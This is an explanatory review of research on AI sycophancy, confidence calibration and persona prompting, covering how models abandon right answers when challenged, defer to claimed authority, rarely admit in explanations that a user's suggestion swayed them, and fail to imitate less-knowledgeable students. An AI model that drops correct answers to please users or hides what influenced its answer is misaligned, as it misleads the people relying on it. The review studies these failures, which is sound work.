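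*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that Wang and colleagues tested the wrong kind of authority. Its prompts attribute the answer to a third person whose recognized role fits the question, as in "A Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is...", and the model's agreement rises steeply with that person's rank. That would fit Du and colleagues' finding that appeals to authority persuade, since those also cite someone other than the user. Part of the explanation may be that anyone can type "I am a professor", which gives a model some reason to discount the claim. It can't be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues' experts made their claims in the first person.

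### What suggestions do to uncertainty estimates

If a user's suggestion changes the answer, a good estimate of confidence should reflect the added risk of error. Sicilia and colleagues converted the model's stated confidence or its token confidence into a probability of being right, using a curve fitted to a small set of graded answers. They compared Brier scores with and without suggestions in the prompt. They also used a forecasting task, in which the model reads part of a conversation and predicts, for instance, whether a negotiation will end in a deal.

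On the forecasting task, the Brier score improved when users made suggestions, and on the ordinary questions it improved or hardly changed. Sicilia and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty estimates remain reliable when users make suggestions. But the Brier score also improves when it becomes easier to predict whether answers are right. If correct suggestions raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, and the estimate for every answer equals that average accuracy, the score improves from 0.24 to 0.09 even though the estimates are no better at picking out errors.

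Their other measure, the Brier skill score, removes this advantage by comparing the estimates with always guessing the average accuracy. It is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that the estimates explain. On the ordinary questions, token confidence explained 6.5% when all the suggestions were wrong and 2.0% when all were right, even though the plain Brier score improved most in the second case. So the model's confidence was of very little use for judging which answers to trust, and was least useful when the suggestions were right.

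As a remedy, Sicilia and colleagues have the conversion formula take into account, for each answer, whether the user made a suggestion and whether the user claimed low confidence, high confidence or neither. When all the suggestions were correct, this raised the explained share from 2.0% to 13.1%. Much of the gain may arise because answers are more often correct after a correct suggestion.

On the forecasting task, the formula helped when users who claimed 20% or 80% confidence were right 20% or 80% of the time. It raised the share of variation that token confidence explained from a negative value to 5.0%. When users were right half the time regardless of the confidence they claimed, token confidence explained only 0.2% with the formula. A company that wanted to correct its product's confidence this way would need to know how reliable its users are.

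The model's explanations rarely reveal the influence either. The researchers had Qwen2 72B explain its forecasts, half of them made after a wrong suggestion, and only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned relying on the user's suggestion.

### A challenge after the answer

An objection such as "Are you sure?" contains no evidence or suggested answer. A model that changes its answer in response may correct an error or replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a simple count of changes doesn't separate the two.

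In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) counted them separately. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to keep its questions out of training data. After each first answer, they tried three follow-ups independently: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence rating from 1 to 100.

| Answers out of 200 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
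|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 169 | 131 | 133 | 73 |
| "Are you sure?": errors corrected | 7 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | 2 | 9 | 72 | 6 |
| "You are wrong!": errors corrected | 11 | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned | 14 | 93 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?" but fewer than a quarter when told "You are wrong!" Sonnet 4.5 kept almost all of its right answers when asked if it was sure, but abandoned 71% of them when told it was wrong. Only Gemini 3 Pro started with high accuracy and stayed close to it in both cases. Llama 4 Scout ended with a few more right answers each time, but it corrected at most 18 of its 127 errors.

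The benchmark's summary score doesn't show this. A model gets two points if it is right both before and after the challenge and one point if it is right only once, so the score is the average of the two accuracies. A model therefore gets one point whether it corrects an error or abandons a right answer.

The confidence score, which adds the stated confidence when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, has a similar problem. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points from 169 right and 31 wrong answers, but it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Its score is therefore weak evidence for Saadat and Nemzer's conclusion that its confidence was the best aligned with correctness.

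The lower scores are more informative. GPT-5.2's total of 8,543 is possible only if it was, on average, at least 29 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The same calculation gives a gap of at least 24 points for Sonnet 4.5. So the two models that abandoned the most right answers did so even though their confidence ratings were higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

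The design lacks a control in which the model answers again without a challenge, and some answers would have changed anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, included this control. They replayed each conversation twice, once with a one-line objection and once without, and measured the difference in how often the answer changed. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models, most of them from 2026.

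Their larger set of questions consists of 240 short moral situations and measures only whether the verdict changes. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the verdict without offering another. How often a model gave way to opinions was almost unrelated to how often it gave way to disputes, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict 3 points more often after the opinion and 15 points more often after the dispute. Claude Opus 5 did not give way to either.

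The opinion changed a model's verdict about 40 percentage points more often when the model's repeated answers to the same situation had disagreed than when they had all agreed. But situations where the answers all agreed were much more common, and they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. So a model can give the same answer every time it is asked and still change it when someone objects.

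Huang and Zhang found that two models reacted in opposite ways to objections on arithmetic questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. When it showed work, it reached the right answer about nine times in ten. After a fairly confident opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually skipped the calculation. Given the same opinion, it switched sides in 98% of the replies that showed no work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often answers change would not distinguish Sonnet 4.6's corrections from Haiku 4.5's abandoned right answers.

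### Stubborn about its own answer, oversensitive to criticism

A model can be biased toward keeping its first answer and still give too much weight to advice against it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, separated these two tendencies in an experiment at Google DeepMind and University College London. They first asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave an answer from a fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, which was between 50% and 100%.

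The advice could agree with the first answer, oppose it, or be blank. In half the cases, the model could see its own first answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced it with "xx", so the model had to decide again without knowing its first choice. With six levels of accuracy, this made 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

The stated accuracy makes it possible to calculate how much the advice should count. If the model's first confidence is c and an adviser who is right with probability r disagrees, then by Bayes' rule:

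ideal confidence = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

A model that is 80% confident in its answer and receives opposing advice from a source that is right 70% of the time should lower its confidence to 63% and keep its answer. The researchers compared this ideal with the model's token confidence in its first answer, which they had adjusted to match its accuracy on the task.

| Gemma 3 12B | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
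|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Confidence minus ideal, blank advice | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Confidence minus ideal, agreeing advice | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Confidence minus ideal, opposing advice | +0.09 | −0.30 |

Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence by 21 points, even though this gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as much as it should have. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had 2.0 times the effect it should have had, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

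These averages show how one model can make both errors. In the example, the ideal drop is 17 points. With the answer hidden, a drop 2.58 times as large takes the model from 80% to about 37%, so it switches answers when it should have kept its own. With the answer visible, the boost adds 21 points to the 80% and the exaggerated drop removes 34, which leaves about 67%. That is close to the ideal only because one error offsets most of the other.

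The clearest evidence of oversensitivity to advice comes from advice that carries no information. When a question has two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so the model should ideally ignore it. Yet when Gemma 3 12B received such advice and could not see its first answer, it switched answers more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%.

When Kumaran and colleagues replaced a model's first answer to an easy question with a wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. However, its tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when they attributed that answer to another model.

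GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B showed both tendencies. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers couldn't test whether it overweighted advice because its internal probabilities weren't available. Most of the detailed results come from one small model and one kind of question. Ordinary users don't state their accuracy, so a real chat has no ideal figure to compare with.

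### Does "Are you sure?" work as a check?

Asking "Are you sure?" isn't a reliable way to check an answer. In Saadat and Nemzer's experiment, it led the four models to correct 35 errors and abandon 89 right answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of those 89, and the other three together corrected more answers than they abandoned. But a user would have to know in advance how their model responds to the question, and the two Claude models' arithmetic results show that this can differ even between models from the same company. "You are wrong!" was worse, with 51 errors corrected and 151 right answers abandoned.

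A model keeping its answer when questioned is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Gemini 3 Pro, the steadiest of the four models, was still wrong on 24 of its 31 errors after being questioned. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined such persistent errors in small open models. Qwen2.5-7B had 81 trivia answers that were still wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but users can do that only if they already know the answer.

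Asking that model to rate its confidence after the challenge didn't help. Its stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user's corrections were improving its accuracy or accuracy stayed the same. Tran found that the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer often rose on the same turns, so two common measures of confidence often moved in opposite directions.

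Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that training or prompting models not to give up right answers without new information can also make them less likely to correct wrong answers when they receive relevant evidence.

Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new evidence. When Tran gave models one retrieved sentence about the question, it fixed 67% to 76% of the persistent errors if it contained the answer, but at most 16% if it didn't. Sentences without the answer also made models change as many as 70% of their right answers to wrong ones. A user who doubts an answer does better to look for a source that answers the question than to ask the model whether it is sure.

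## Does telling a model it is an expert or a novice change its answers or its confidence?

Telling a model that it is an expert rarely makes its answers to factual questions more accurate. Telling it that it is a layperson or a small child lowered accuracy in some experiments and hardly changed it in others. In models from 2024, confidence estimates followed the stereotype of the role much more closely than accuracy did. The little evidence on newer models shows small shifts in confidence that vary by model.

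### Why people recommended expert roles

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, that recommended starting prompts with "Act as a" and a role. The paper also identifies 21 research papers that used personas to improve a model's performance. Fifteen of these tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which ones.

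*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early studies to find that personas affect accuracy. The researchers gave Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary school to professional level. Each prompt asked "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" Accuracy was highest when the persona was an expert in the question's subject, lower for experts in other subjects from the same broad field, and lower still for experts from other fields.

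This shows that the right expert does better than the wrong one, but not that an expert role is better than no role. The personas that Salewski and colleagues called neutral were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person", and a model that plays an average person convincingly should do badly on a college exam.

Their largest effect came from a different task. ChatGPT wrote short descriptions of 196 kinds of car in the voice of people of different ages, and an image-recognition program used the descriptions to identify photographs. The program was correct about 4% of the time with descriptions by a "2-year-old" and 54.9% of the time with those by a "20-year-old". The score measures how much useful detail the descriptions contain. A good imitation of a two-year-old mentions wheels and noises and leaves out the details that distinguish one sedan from another, so the model may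 know just as much about cars in either role.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared 162 roles, from "software engineer" to "mother", with a prompt that gave no role, using 2,410 MMLU questions. The current version of the paper covers nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy, particularly in Llama-3-70B. In the two Qwen2.5 models in the main analysis, no role changed accuracy significantly.

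In Zheng and colleagues' data, models were 0.4 percentage points more accurate with a role that matched the topic than with one that didn't. The difference is statistically significant but too small to notice, although the researchers point out that many prompting guides recommend matching roles.

They also tested whether choosing a different role for each question helps. Accuracy rose significantly when they picked the best of the 162 roles for each question after seeing the results, but this would happen with any 162 variations of a prompt, as long as the answers vary at all. In practice, the role has to be chosen in advance. The researchers trained classifiers to do this and tried several simpler strategies, but most did only slightly better than choosing at random, and with Qwen they did worse. Meincke and colleagues had the same problem with "Please", which helped a great deal on one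 question and hurt just as much on another.

The content of a role does affect what a model writes, even though it doesn't reliably make the answers better. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in seven models. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in every model and on every set of questions, some of which concerned beliefs and values.

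### Experts, laypeople and toddlers on hard questions

In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil and colleagues (2025) tested the advice on six models with harder questions, using the 198 in GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU. They asked each question 25 times with each of twelve prompts. On GPQA Diamond alone, that gives 4,950 answers per model for each prompt, so random variation between runs is unlikely to hide or create an effect. Repeating the 198 questions doesn't make them more representative of other questions, however.

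Expert roles that matched the subject generally made no significant difference. The exceptions were among Google's Gemini models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which benefited somewhat from a matching role. Roles as experts in the wrong field also mostly made little difference, but they sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because models refused to answer. In one case, a model given a mismatched role declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials. If refusals count as wrong answers, such a role can greatly lower a model's score without changing what the model would have answered.

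Low-knowledge roles did more damage. Telling a model that it was a layperson or a toddler generally reduced its accuracy. This is a problem for users who want correct answers, but lower accuracy is appropriate when the goal is to imitate a toddler realistically, and for that purpose the drop was arguably too small.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results are a little more favorable to expert roles. They tested nine open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 27 tasks totaling more than 21,000 questions. The expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert.

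Most of the benefit came from expert roles that another model wrote to fit each question. It wrote them at three levels of detail, so a question about ancient Crete might get an "expert in history", an "expert in ancient history" or an "expert in Minoan civilization". The two narrower levels improved accuracy significantly on average, but fixed roles, such as "expert in biology" for every biology question, did not.

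The narrow roles may work as hints. One example is an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", the operation that rounds a number up. Adding that role to a math problem shows the model which concept the problem depends on, which a general role like "you are a math expert" does not do.

The same study found that irrelevant personal details about the model can lower accuracy. The researchers told models "Your name is..." with one of twelve names, or "Your favorite color is..." with one of six colors. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. The study measured the worst name or color for each task, which exaggerates the effect of a typical one. But names and colors also lowered accuracy significantly on average, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

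### Do longer expert descriptions do more harm?

Many prompt templates add decades of experience, prizes and careful habits to "you are a physicist". Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested persona descriptions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest.

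These figures seem to describe a single model. The paper's full results list a separate baseline for each of five small models, and only Qwen2.5-7B, at 71.7%, comes close to 71.6%. The others suffered anything from slight to enormous losses:

| MMLU accuracy | No persona | Persona chosen for the subject | Average of all twelve personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
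| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The last two are small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. In three of the five models, the right persona did about as much damage as an average one. It did slightly more in Llama-3.1-8B and clearly less only in Qwen2.5-7B. So in most of these models, the damage seems to have little to do with expertise.

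On social science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% with a persona. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25%. Hu and colleagues had no social scientist among their twelve expert personas, so for these questions they used a description of "a highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant".

The score of 21.8% is below chance, which suggests a fault in the measurement more than a loss of knowledge. Hu and colleagues scored these questions by the probabilities of the answer letters because they wanted to measure the model's knowledge separately from its ability to follow a format. Hua and colleagues found this method unstable, and a long persona may disturb it much as a change of layout does.

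The researchers suggest that a persona may switch the model into following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining. They don't test this directly, but it fits their other finding that personas help with things a model learns in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. On 80 conversations that another model graded from 1 to 10, long personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding.

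Each of those conversation categories contains only ten questions, so differences of half a point are weak evidence. The claim that personas consistently help with style also doesn't hold across the five models. With the matching expert persona, the writing grade fell in four models and the role-play grade in two. Mistral-7B's average over all eight categories dropped from 8.74 to 7.16. The safety result is more convincing, because refusals rose with the safety persona in all three ordinary chat models.

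All of these models are small by current standards, so the study provides little evidence about how a long expert description affects a leading model of late 2026. It is still a reason to test such a description before adopting it, since the description adds tokens and has no demonstrated benefit for accuracy.

### What an expert role changes in an open-ended answer

People often use expert roles for tasks other than multiple-choice questions. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology for *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered each question with no role, a simple expert role, and more detailed roles that a program picked from a collection of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced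 them.

| Grade out of 5 | No role | Simple expert role | Detailed role picked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The averages are nearly identical because giving the model a role added depth to its answers but made them harder to read, and these effects cancel out. The answers also got longer, with more caveats and technical terms. Some of the gain in depth comes from the study's design, because the researchers wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, which a grader may well take as a sign of expertise.

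Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers averaged 4.40 with the detailed roles and 4.38 without a role. On requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, they averaged 4.32 with the detailed roles and 4.44 without. The evidence for dropping the role when you want an explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding one when you want advice. Neither result is evidence that the role made the content more correct, and accuracy grades were slightly lower with a role.

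### Does confidence follow the role?

If an expert role raises a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, it makes overconfidence worse. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested for this effect in Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level, with ten questions in each prompt.

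Accuracy and confidence were measured with separate prompts. In the accuracy prompt, the model received a role, such as an expert in the subject, a "layman" or a "randomly chosen person", and answered the ten questions with letters only. In the confidence prompt, the model estimated, without answering any of the questions, how many of the ten would be right. This method itself affects calibration.

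All three models gave high estimates for experts and low ones for laypeople, while accuracy stayed about the same in every role. This looks like a clear case of stereotyping. For the role of a randomly chosen person, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o gave estimates clearly below the accuracy they achieved, while Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates were closer to its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues summarize this with an overplacement score, adapted from Moore and Healy's work on how people compare themselves with others:

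overplacement score = (confidence in other − accuracy as other) − (confidence in self − accuracy as self)

Here "self" is the model with no role and "other" is the role it is given. Suppose a model with no role predicts it will get 70% right and gets 60%. The table gives invented results for the same model in two roles.

| Invented example | Estimate | Accuracy | Estimate minus accuracy | Overplacement score |
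|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 70% | 60% | +10 | |
| Expert | 90% | 61% | +29 | +19 |
| Layperson | 30% | 59% | −29 | −39 |

A positive score means that the model overestimates the role by more than it overestimates itself, which is the reverse of what Moore and Healy call overplacement. Because the score is a difference, a model that overestimates both itself and the expert by 30 points scores zero despite being poorly calibrated.

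A more serious problem is that Xu and colleagues used different kinds of prompts to measure accuracy and confidence. They told the model "You are a {role}" when measuring accuracy, but when measuring confidence they described "A" as an expert or a layman in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer correctly. The model was therefore estimating someone else's performance, and a low estimate for a layperson facing graduate-level physics is sensible and may be correct.

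In the invented example, a real layperson might get 30% of the questions right. The model's estimate of 30% would then be exactly right, but the model would still get a score of −39, because the formula compares the estimate with the model's own accuracy while playing a layperson. The experiment therefore shows that these models have sensible-looking expectations of how accurate experts and laypeople are, but that their own accuracy in those roles doesn't match the expectations. It doesn't show that a model told "you are an expert" becomes more confident in its own answers.

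### Demographic roles

The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem, because both prompts address the model directly. They told the model "You are a {race} {gender} in the {age} age group" and then asked how many questions "you" can answer correctly. They used four races, three genders and four age groups. None of these indicates how much physics a person knows, so ideally the estimate shouldn't change.

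Accuracy hardly changed between groups, so differences in the gap between confidence and accuracy came mainly from confidence. The three models behaved quite differently:

| | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Underconfident in every group | Underconfident in every group | More balanced |
| Gender | Lowest for women | Lowest for women | Almost no difference |
| Race | Lower for Asian roles | Lower for White and Asian roles | Small differences |
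| Age | Lower for 18–24 and 55+ | Lower for 18–24 and 55+ | Very small differences |

The result for women is the easiest to recognize as a stereotype, since the questions were all about science. The results for race are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction says that Asian roles were more confident than the others, which would fit a familiar stereotype, but its detailed results and conclusion say that they were less confident. The detailed results are presumably correct, and there the affected groups differed between the two models that showed a racial difference.

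Two models in the paper's appendix, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B, didn't show the general underconfidence. Their confidence was higher relative to their accuracy in all the demographic groups, so giving a model a human identity doesn't always make it underconfident. GPT-4o's more even results suggest that developers can reduce such differences. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and it is unknown whether the models of 2026 still have them.

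A role that lowers a model's confidence in all its answers works like the blanket cut in the earlier worked example, since playing a 60-year-old woman gives the model no information about which answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues report averages for the roles and don't test whether any role improved how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence under an expert prompt in newer models

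The best evidence on more recent models comes from a side experiment in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash read comments on news stories, rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5, and then rated their confidence in that judgment on another 5-point scale. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. In one condition the prompt began "You are an expert in logical reasoning and argument analysis."

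The following averages combine results for all the labels the researchers attached to the comments, such as "written by AI". The gap is the difference between the average logic ratings of sound and fallacious comments, so a larger gap means the model was better at telling them apart.

| | Confidence, plain prompt | Confidence, expert prompt | Gap, plain prompt | Gap, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
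| GPT-5.2 | 4.39 | 4.27 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.64 | 4.83 | 1.80 | 1.78 |

The expert prompt made Gemini slightly more confident and GPT-5.2 slightly less confident, and barely changed Sonnet 4.5's confidence. The results show no general rise in confidence, and the largest change is less than a fifth of a point.

With the expert prompt, the gap between Sonnet 4.5's ratings of sound and fallacious comments shrank by more than a third, mostly because it rated the sound ones more harshly. Its confidence stayed the same. The gap is close to a measure of accuracy, so this result is the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found in their experiments, where confidence changed and accuracy didn't. It is no better for a user who relies on the confidence rating.

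This result comes from a single task. Unlike answering a factual quiz, judging whether an argument is sloppy is partly a matter of taste, so a stricter standard isn't necessarily a worse one. The expert prompt also told the model to evaluate the comment "carefully", so the role may not explain the whole effect.

Assigning a model a personality has similarly mixed effects. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) tested models with assigned personalities on judging the relevance of search results. It reports that most models, especially the larger ones, tended to be confident even when wrong, while smaller ones such as Llama-3-8B were often not confident enough when right. The effect of a personality on overconfidence or underconfidence varied with the model's size and design.

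### Why did low-knowledge roles lower accuracy in one study and not in another?

Basil and colleagues found that models are generally less accurate when they play a layperson or a toddler, but Xu and colleagues found that playing a layperson hardly changes accuracy. Both findings can be right because the experiments differed in several ways.

The choice of roles explains part of the difference. A toddler can't answer a graduate-level chemistry question, so a model playing one can't both stay in role and answer correctly. "You are a layman" creates much less conflict, since an ordinary adult may know some science and can always guess. But models given the layperson role in Basil and colleagues' study also did worse, so the toddler role can't explain all of it.

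Models also differ in how far they adjust their answers to a role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with education in 51% to 88% of the tasks. In the smaller models and every Qwen model, education mostly had no significant relationship with accuracy. A researcher who tested only Qwen would have concluded that low-knowledge roles are harmless. Differences between models may not fully explain Xu and colleagues' results, however, because one of the responsive models, Llama-3.1-70B, is a close relative of the Llama-3-70B they tested.

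Question difficulty also matters, because a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Without a role, Claude 3 Sonnet got only 26.7% of the expert-level physics questions right, and guessing would give 25%. But it got 88% of the high school biology questions right, so its accuracy there could have fallen much further. Difficulty therefore explains only some of the stability.

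Across all nine models, Luz de Araujo and colleagues estimate that each step in education adds 0.7 percentage points to accuracy, or about 3.5 points from the bottom of the scale to the top. Xu and colleagues describe accuracy as "relatively consistent" between roles, but it could still differ by two or three points. Basil and colleagues ran 25 trials per question, so they were better able to detect a small loss.

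Xu and colleagues' result probably isn't due to their allowing only letters as answers, which gave the model no opportunity to reason like a layperson before choosing. Hu and colleagues also looked only at letters, and their personas had some of the largest effects on record. No experiment has tested the same models with both sets of roles and both sets of questions, so how much the roles and the questions each contribute to the difference in results is a matter of judgment. Most likely, a brief low-knowledge role lowers accuracy by a few points on average, by much more in some models when the role is extreme, and by almost nothing in models that interpret "you are a layman" as a remark about tone.

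## Can a model answer as someone who knows less than it does?

A model told to know less usually doesn't answer like someone who knows less. In recent tests, some models given such instructions scored far above the children they were imitating. Others denied having heard of a product, but their ratings of it still seemed to reflect what they knew. Removing information from the prompt brings a model's average score much closer to real people's, but the same questions aren't hard for the model as for those people.

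### What a knowledge profile contains

With a one-line role such as "you are a layperson", the model must infer what that person knows. A knowledge profile lists which facts or skills the simulated person has mastered, which they confuse, and which they have never heard of.

Trainee teachers can practice on simulated students, and teachers can use them to try out questions before a real exam. Market researchers have models fill in questionnaires as thousands of different customers. Developers also need simulated users to test their chatbots, and a user who understands everything is a poor test of whether a chatbot explains things clearly.

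Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KnowSim*, built simulated users whose knowledge changes during a conversation. Each concept in a topic has one of four labels: unaware, struggling, partial understanding or knows well. A good explanation moves a concept up one level, but only if the user already understands the concepts it depends on. The researchers compared the simulated results with 705 sessions in which real people used an assistant. Where the human results clearly favored one assistant or teaching style, the simulation favored the same one 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

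Unlike a real beginner, a model playing one has already learned the expert's method and can't unlearn it on request, so the method may still shape its answers. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They therefore ask that a simulated student with a particular misconception not only score lower but also make the same mistake wherever the misconception applies, and otherwise perform at its stated level.

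### Students who confuse two rules

*Generative Students* (Lu and Wang, 2024) tested an early form of the knowledge profile. The profiles covered heuristic evaluation, which finds faults in software by checking its design against ten rules of thumb, such as "error prevention" and "user control and freedom". A typical profile described a student who had mastered five rules, confused two with each other and did not know the other three.

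The prompt showed GPT-4 the student's past answers instead of only describing the student. For each mastered rule, it included a question that the student had answered correctly. For the confused pair, it included two questions, and in each the student had chosen one rule when the other was correct. It contained nothing about the unknown rules. Lu and Wang created 45 such students and gave each one 20 new questions with four options. These are the results for students with five mastered rules and one confused pair:

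| The correct answer is a rule the student... | Right, no confused rule among the other options | Right, confused rule among the other options |
|---|---|---|
| has mastered | 85.2% | 72.4% |
| confuses with another | 35.6% | 11.0% |
| does not know | 52.1% | 34.5% |

The answers mostly follow the profile. The 52.1% for unknown rules is harder to interpret, because it is about twice the rate expected from guessing. In its reasons, GPT-4 often wrote that the student could rule out the options they had mastered, as a real student might. But GPT-4's own knowledge of the right answer would also raise this figure, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

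Lu and Wang also compared the simulated students with 100 college students who answered the same questions. The share of correct answers per question correlated at 0.72 between the two groups. The simulated students answered about 52% of questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for the real students. The simulated students' errors depended heavily on the instructor's list of common confusions. On one question, 51 of the 67 real students who answered incorrectly chose the same wrong rule. That confusion wasn't on the list, so the simulated students did better than the real ones on that question.

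While writing the prompt, the researchers found by trial and error that when they told GPT-4 to be the student and answer, it often gave the right answer even on rules that, according to the profile, the student was confused about. When they told it to be a teacher and predict the student's answer, it followed the profile more closely. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment with layperson roles, the model could apparently describe a person's ignorance better than it could imitate it.

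### "Act like a fifth-grader"

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with real children. Balog and Bakken collected more than 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who read short texts and answered questions about them. They split the classes into two halves and used one as the target for the simulations. Pupils in that half got 68.7% of the answers right, and pupils in the other half got 66.1%.

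Six models then took the same tests, with instructions to answer as a typical 10-to-11-year-old would and a note that the student may not always be right. Their accuracy was between 95.6% and 98.5%. Within each company's pair of models, the more capable one was further from the children's scores. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference in the two models tested this way.

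The real pupils' scores also varied widely, while nearly all the simulated pupils scored almost perfectly. Random guessing produced scores closer to the real pupils' than any of the six models did, by the researchers' measure of how much two sets of scores differ.

Balog and Bakken also asked for the right score directly, by telling two models to play a below-average reader who gets 65% to 70% of the answers right. Llama 3.3 70B's score hardly changed and stayed 27.7 points from the pupils' average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* found similarly inconsistent results with 489 questions from an American national assessment. Specifying a school grade in the prompt changed the scores of 11 models, but whether a model then matched the average student depended on the model and the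 prompt.

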